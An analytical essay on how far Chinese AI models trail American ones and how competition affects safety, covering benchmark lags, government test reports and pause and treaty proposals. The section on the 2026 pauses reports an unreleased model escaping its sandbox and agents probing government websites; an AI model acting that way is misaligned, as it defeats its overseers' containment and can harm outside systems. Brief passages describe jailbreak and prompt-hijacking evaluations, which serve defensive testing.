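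Allowing for uncertainty in the scores also changes the estimated lag. In Epoch AI's study of open and closed models from January to May 2026, the average lag was four months. Epoch repeatedly drew random samples of its test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

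The forward-looking gap, or the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's American frontier, is harder to estimate. In July, scaling01 used trend lines to project that they would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90% range was about nine to 14 months, assuming that past trends continued.

A month of lag also means a bigger gap in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. Over the first five months of 2026, the best open models were eight ECI points behind on average. *The Epoch Brief* gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If K3.1 Pro equals Fable 5.1 on this index, as it does on Raschka's, it was also eight points behind Fable 5.2. The lag would then have fallen from four months to three while the gap in ability stayed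 the same. K3.1 Pro might do worse, since Kimi K3 looked weaker on ECI than on Artificial Analysis's indexes.

### CAISI's reports on Kimi and DeepSeek

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%, but trailed on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where it scored 40.0% against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, it scored 56.2% against GPT-5's 63.0%. CAISI also found that Kimi's answers to politically sensitive questions agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

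CAISI's report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more disputed because DeepSeek's own results were much better. V4-Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, on the tests DeepSeek published, but it was closer to GPT-5, then eight months old, on CAISI's tests. The scores below are percentages from CAISI's report.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
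| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

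DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the first six tests and was at most five points behind on the other two, but it trailed by 14 to 17 points on the last three. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and hacking and abstract puzzles had only one test each, so the three tests on which DeepSeek's model did worst carry half the combined weight of these nine. Another equally reasonable weighting would have produced a shorter lag.

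Critics can also object that nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, which tests models on rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI built the benchmark and has kept it private, though it has promised a detailed description later. DeepSeek's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. CAISI also belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, which gives it an interest in finding that China is behind.

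However, CAISI took sensible precautions. It chose its tests before seeing the results and ran the model on its own rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation probably does not explain the low scores. The eight-month estimate is probably fair for unfamiliar, difficult tasks, but less convincing as a single figure for everything the model can do.

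### Why private tests show a larger gap

In mid-2026, open models trailed closed ones by about four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. The figures come from roughly 110 comparisons across 17 tests. Each comparison measures the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score, such as 60%. Counting only Chinese open models gives almost the same results from mid-2024 onwards.

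Artificial Analysis ran into the same problem in its rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private material to its index in September, saying this would "prevent gaming". Willison noted that the index gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on 23 October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version that gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. Opus 5.5 still had 58 points and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46.

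Developers may have trained their models on public test questions, perhaps by accident. They may also have trained them heavily on similar problems, which raises scores without improving other work as much. Epoch thinks it plausible that open-model developers do more of this. American companies also have more business customers to show them what goes wrong in real use, which should help their models on unfamiliar tasks.

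The tests may exaggerate the gap. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models on another company's servers instead of the developer's own, and these copies may perform slightly worse. Some private tests are also not hidden from every developer. OpenAI, for example, has had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Private tests also cover different subjects from public ones. All the reasoning tests in the comparison of 17 were private, so a model that was weak at reasoning would do worse on the private tests, just as a model tuned to public questions would.

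The new version of the Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to long agent tasks, so the secrecy of its tests cannot explain K3.1 Pro's whole nine-point drop. Chinese models also do not do badly on every private test. On FrontierCode 2.0, where software maintainers judge whether they would accept a model's changes, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 28%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

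Several independent testers have found the same pattern, so some tuning to public tests is likely. Kimi K3, for example, beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, but on FrontierMath it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from tuning. Testers could find out by writing new questions that closely match the public ones in subject and difficulty, and running both sets in the same way.

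### Countries, licences and release dates

The gap between China and the United States is distinct from the gap between open and closed models, though people often treat them as the same. The two have been similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones are closed. On 3 December, Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for China's K3.1 Pro, so China led by about three months among open models. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed, so it belongs in a comparison of countries but isn't evidence of how far open models trail.

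The backward-looking estimates cover only models that the public can use, but the companies also have unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after the staff did. According to scaling01, the February version may not have been the one Anthropic later described.

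Release dates understate a laboratory's lead if it holds its models back for longer than its competitors do. American companies may well do this, because they spend more time on safety tests and have faced legal uncertainty over releasing models with strong hacking skills. The safety testing alone could add a month to the gap, according to scaling01. This is only a guess, since outsiders don't know how long Chinese companies hold their models back either.

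A lag also doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would advance on their own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish capabilities that come from Chinese computing, talent and data from those derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation. If American companies slowed, progress in the second kind would presumably slow too, so a three-month American pause would not necessarily give China the lead even if its models were three months behind.

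### The gap at the end of 2026

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models widened from 12 points in late October to 18 in early December, as the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one. In early December Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 12th with 47, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places. Huxiu compares the 18-point gap with one of four points in January, but much of that increase reflects a change in the index's tests. The October and December scores come from the same version.

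That is consistent with Raschka's three months. The American companies released several strong models that autumn, so a short lag covered a large difference in score. A few weeks is also too short to establish a trend. In July, when Kimi K3 ranked third on the same firm's index, scaling01 calculated that Chinese models would overtake American ones on it in late 2027 if the trends held, but on ECI the trend lines never crossed.

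On current evidence, the best Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind American ones, nearer three on familiar kinds of work and nearer eight on new and difficult problems. Hacking falls towards the upper end. In October Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Estimates near zero usually come from users' votes on chat responses or from tests that the developers chose.

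### Price, adoption and industry

Some observers think the ranking of the best models gets too much attention. Gul contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones, any of which may be strong enough to change what AI costs. On this view, the countries are also competing on price, number of users and the use of AI in industry, and China could do well on these without ever having the best model.

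Price was a strong reason to use Chinese models for most of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. K3.1 Pro then came out at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol.

Token prices can mislead because some models use many more tokens to do the same job. CAISI compared the cost of finished tasks and found DeepSeek-V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model compared, because CAISI had excluded those that were much weaker or had much higher token prices. A customer choosing between V4-Pro and an expensive frontier model would see a larger saving. CAISI also left out PortBench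 and the abstract puzzles for technical reasons, and it counted only tasks that both models solved, which excludes money spent on failed attempts.

By December, Chinese models had lost their price advantage in at least one important comparison. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Buyers can no longer assume that a Chinese model will cost less, although other Chinese models may be cheaper and anyone can run open weights on their own machines.

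China's lead in the use of open models is better established. It does not extend to every release, since a month after Kimi K2 Thinking came out, it had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age. Use also depends on whether a model is good enough for a particular job. A company that sorts invoices or answers routine questions gains little from a better model once the one it has works reliably. Mozilla makes a similar point with figures from METR, a group that measures how long a task takes a skilled human and whether a model can complete it. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length they can manage doubles about every 5.5 months. That implies a lag of

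5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

For work that takes a person less than eight hours, Mozilla concluded, either kind of model would do.

The industrial argument relies on China's factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, 54% of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. In August 2025 China's government set a target of more than 70% penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027. These figures show that China has many places that could use AI and a government that wants them to, but they are weak evidence that Chinese industry already uses large models better. Most industrial robots still repeat fixed movements, and the 70% figure is a goal rather than a measure of current use.

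Having the most advanced model still matters more for some purposes than for others. A factory can wait six months for a better model without losing much. A company that uses AI to find flaws in its software before attackers do, or to develop its next model, may lose much more from the same delay.

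## What the competition does to safety

A company that spends an extra month on safety tests gives its rivals a month to catch up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

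The worry that competition makes AI development less safe predates GPT-3. An Oxford research institute published a mathematical model of the problem in 2013, which is still useful because it shows what has to be true for a race to be dangerous.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score finishes first:

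score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The larger µ is, the more skill matters to winning compared with cutting corners on safety.

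Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, neither knows how capable either team is, and both start with complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005, so it gains at most 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. This loss is at least as large as the gain, so both teams keep complete safety.

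Now suppose one team has a capability of 1.4 and the other 1.0, and both know it. With complete safety the leader scores only 0.4, so the weaker team can win by setting its own safety anywhere below 0.6. The weaker team sees the leader's success as no better than a disaster, so it will keep cutting as long as that could win it the race. With no precautions at all it would score 1.0. The leader has to lower its own safety to 0.4 to stay ahead, and it wins with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability,

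leader's safety = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1.

In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. With these values of e and µ, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so the stronger team wins and the chance of disaster is 30%. The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas with the same e and µ.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
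|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger because each team is less likely to win. A team's extra risk only matters to it if it wins, so a team with one chance in five has less reason to be careful than a team with one in two. The danger can fall, however, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

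Knowledge of rivals raises the danger because a leader that sees another team close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about capabilities, even their own, though when enmity is low it is sometimes safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own. Lower enmity also reduces the danger. When two teams have full knowledge, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 42% to 23%.

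These percentages are not forecasts. The model describes a single race in which teams choose their precautions once, whereas real developers release a new AI system every few months and can learn from a bad one. The model also ignores that precautions can win customers. On the other hand, it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, when real developers that come second or third can also do harm.

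The model is more useful for identifying which conditions matter. It predicts that precautions will suffer when developers know a good deal about each other and are close in capability. Both conditions are present, since independent testers rank most new AI systems within days and the leading American companies are close together.

### Race talk and Beijing's aims

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race, as well as an actual race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. In the 2013 model, such talk raises e. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", a belief that corresponds to an e of 1 or higher.

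Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in 2025, opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Transformer also reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai just afterwards said this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. These anecdotes show how people use the idea of a race, but they don't show how much safety work it has prevented.

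Some researchers doubt that Beijing is in the race that Washington describes. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article by Ó hÉigeartaigh in The Wire China, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's scarce chips into one large project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

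This is good evidence about the government but weaker evidence about the companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and their models are only months behind the American ones. Competitors that close can put pressure on the American companies, whatever the Chinese government wants.

The doubts about Beijing also do not affect the race inside the United States, since Anthropic and OpenAI would still be competing with each other if China stopped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

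### Whether a careful leader needs a margin

If the leader's safety depends on its lead, a careful company in front might make everyone safer. Amodei makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but says the aim is to set an example that others have to follow, not to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

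Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore makes its rivals race on capability as well as on safety. If even the best safety practices are far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, the gain in safety is not worth the added speed. Amodei's main evidence is personal experience of recruiting, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect is.

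The leader in the race can also slow down without being overtaken, but only for as long as its lead lasts. In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is usually no more than six to 12 months. A two-year American slowdown would erase that lead unless China slowed as well, either by agreement or because it depends on American chips and model outputs. Amodei wants to pursue an agreement while keeping the export controls.

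Some critics think even this is too much, as in Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Others think the lead is much too short to rely on. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires a deal with China. The group proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

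### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

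Anthropic reserved a similar right in its October 2024 policy. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the framework's protections might depend on what others did.

A sensible argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, a strict filter on a second model annoys honest customers and protects few people. But a company that promises only to be stricter than the least careful developer lets that developer set its standard. This is close to the process in the 2013 model, where each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others. OpenAI's conditions should slow that process, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

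### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company also moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that they might be hard to persuade.

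OpenAI soon stopped again without any announced agreement, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company's agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's frontier training ran without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

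On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

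Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has postponed one large training run while its other research continues.

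The forecasters expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. They estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These are medians of very wide distributions.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic gave up anything by pausing, since it may have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its chips for the later stages of training. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing how the company used its computers during those weeks.

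Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down, and doubted that the industry should police itself. Anthropic would keep its lead if every company slowed down equally, which raises a question about the motive for the plan.

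The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever stops first, but they fit the fuller version reasonably well. OpenAI stopped after its own systems had got out of control, when continuing might have harmed it more than stopping. Anthropic slowed down while its model was ranked first and the best Chinese model was falling further behind on the same index, which is when a leader risks least by being careful. Neither company has yet shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its place.

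### Safety practice in China

Chinese developers have published less about safety than the leading American ones, but in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments on testing and transparency. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework for severe risks.

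Outside safety ratings have been poor. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. It gave a D or lower to Meta, xAI and all three Chinese developers it assessed, so nationality explains only part of the difference. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that does careful work in private will score badly.

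Moonshot has gone furthest in giving up performance for safety. To limit misuse, it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, Constantin reported. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the possible gain. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

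Even so, a company under commercial pressure chose to release a weaker model than it could have. The method also suits open weights, because users can fairly easily stop a model from refusing requests, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the material and train the model on it.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model's hacking ability. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

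One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks use real flaws, all found since 2023, in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a version of the software with a known flaw and scores points for each stage of turning that flaw into an attack, up to full control of the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) that had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June. But K3 never gained full control, which the best closed models managed in about half the tasks.

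The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to work through 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. K3 averaged 17 steps, six more than GLM-5.2 but far fewer than the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven.

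UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack than the simulated one used in the test, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path deliberately left for the attacker to find. The testers called the results preliminary, partly because K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few evaluations.

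K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran without the outer safeguards that their public versions have. K3 is clearly weaker at hacking, but for an attacker without special access, a weaker model that attempts the task may be more useful than a stronger one whose safeguards block the request.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

Another case was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI compared its safeguards with those of American models as ordinary customers get them.

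In one test, CAISI made 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 published "jailbreaks", wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks as technical jobs, with no stated bad intention. So its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to what it would do. That is a hard problem for any developer, because people who defend networks need much of the same help.

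GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its results do not measure how dangerous the answers would be.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. When CAISI's software kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

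Z.ai had published no results of its own for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai's commercial service may have. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the model without those filters.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer filter requests to the copies, cut off a user or withdraw the model. CAISI (2026) noted that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however strong. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 therefore show the minimum that a determined person could get the model to do.

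Open releases let new teams start close to the frontier, which shrinks the leader's advantage and adds competitors. In most cases, the 2013 model predicts that both changes will reduce safety.

Open weights also have benefits. CAISI's work supports the argument GLM-130B's developers made for letting outsiders study a model's weights. Because CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2, it could run tests of mathematics, science, programming, hacking, hijacking and safeguards on its own machines. The two institutes could run only a few hacking tests on K3, which was not yet open.

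But this kind of scrutiny usually comes too late to affect the release it examines. CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model became available for anyone to download. The K3 results came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, and Moonshot still published them. Outside tests can still warn defenders and help the developer with its next model. Developers could benefit more from these tests by giving testers the weights a month or two before the public, though a company in a close race has a reason not to wait.

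Defenders also gain from models that they can run privately and that no foreign government can switch off. Attackers gain in the same way, so the balance depends partly on who can act faster. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by six or seven months. In that time, companies with access to the closed models can look for and fix flaws that open models will later be able to exploit. The fixes only protect organisations that install them, and many are slow to do so.

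K3's results suggest that releasing a model at its level adds a moderate hacking risk. It succeeded in one of ten attempts against an undefended network, and stronger closed models already existed, though their safeguards would have hindered an attacker. The benefits for research and defence probably outweigh this risk. This may not be true of K3's successors, because a score of 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, even after the company removed the most obvious training material, suggests that the skill is growing quickly.

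Biology is a stronger reason for caution. A software company can fix a flaw within days, but vaccines take much longer, so a six-month lag between closed and open models gives biological defenders little time to prepare. If tests showed that a model gave untrained people substantial, accurate help towards a biological weapon, its usefulness to researchers would hardly justify releasing the weights, because the release could not be undone. CAISI's biology test cannot show whether GLM-5.2 is close to that point. Finding out would require experts to check its answers and, ideally, a controlled trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet.

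## Rules and agreements under competition

The main argument for rules that bind everyone is that a developer that pauses for safety loses less if its rivals have to pause too. The usual objection is that China would not follow such rules. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) described a common argument among people concerned with AI safety: the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Many people in the industry who defended American strategy to Thompson began by saying they were not China experts.

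Supporters of an American lead say the United States should not slow down. Supporters of a treaty think China might agree to limits. Others would threaten sabotage to deter a rush for dominance, and some governments outside the United States and China hope to gain influence by acting together.

### Keeping an American lead

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, said the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

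On this view, AI will change which armies are strongest and which industries grow, and the country whose chips and models everyone uses will set the standards. Strict American rules would reduce growth and do little for safety if Chinese developers ignored them. The plan therefore called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports to allies and better enforcement of chip controls.

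The United States probably leads China by only three to eight months. That gives it little protection against Chinese AI, and a lead of any length does not by itself keep American models under control. Amodei argues that a country in front has time to be careful and something to bargain with. This helps only if Washington is willing to bargain, and a government that wants unchallenged dominance has little to offer Beijing.

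### Negotiated limits

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, argued for a more gradual approach in an interview, 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. Miailhe noted that some founders of the field put the risk of catastrophe at around 20%, while aviation and nuclear power accept only risks far below 1%. Miailhe wants the United States and China to start with shared red lines on loss of control and criminal misuse, and a system for reporting and responding to incidents, which other countries could join later. Miailhe argued that if either power refused all limits, nobody else would have much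 reason to slow down.

A treaty strict enough to prevent superintelligence would have serious drawbacks. Everyone would give up some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could abuse its new powers to control computing. Cheating is the main worry, because a secret project gains most when everyone else has stopped. Supporters reply that frontier training needs so many chips that a government could hardly hide it. That is true of the largest training runs, but smaller ones could be hidden.

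The Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that near-parity between the United States and China makes an agreement easier to reach, because both powers have to accept any global arrangement. A country far behind would be reluctant to freeze its position. But parity also makes an agreement more necessary, because in the 2013 race model, teams take the most risks when they know they are close.

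### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try to build such AI.

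Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this already roughly described relations between the great powers, because data centres are easy to attack. They wanted governments to make the threat more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities. The idea has moved somewhat closer to practical planning. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a former national security adviser that calls for the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development.

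Nuclear deterrence depends on acts that everyone can recognise, such as a missile launch. Progress towards dangerous AI is gradual, and the decisive step might be a better algorithm running in an ordinary data centre. A government could therefore strike too early or too late. Developers also keep saved copies of their models, so a cyberattack might delay them by only weeks. An air strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

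Supporters reply that uncertainty can deter, and that leaders who fear sabotage have a reason to let inspectors in. The second point seems only partly right to me if nobody has agreed what inspectors may see, so the threat of sabotage looks more useful for backing an agreement than for replacing one.

### Coalitions of other countries

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies.) Such countries have some leverage because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory.

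This leverage would be difficult to use because these suppliers depend on American technology and customers, and their governments depend on American military protection. Coalition members would also compete with each other for chips and investment. Advocates can reply that a coalition doesn't need to match the two powers to be useful, because it can share tests, negotiate access together and set conditions for selling in its markets. The EU already sets such conditions, which makes it the best evidence for the strategy.

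### China's offer

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same day, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The 13-point plan supports open-source development, shared standards, help for poorer countries to build AI, and a central role for the United Nations. On safety, it calls for risk testing, emergency plans and the sharing of information about threats.

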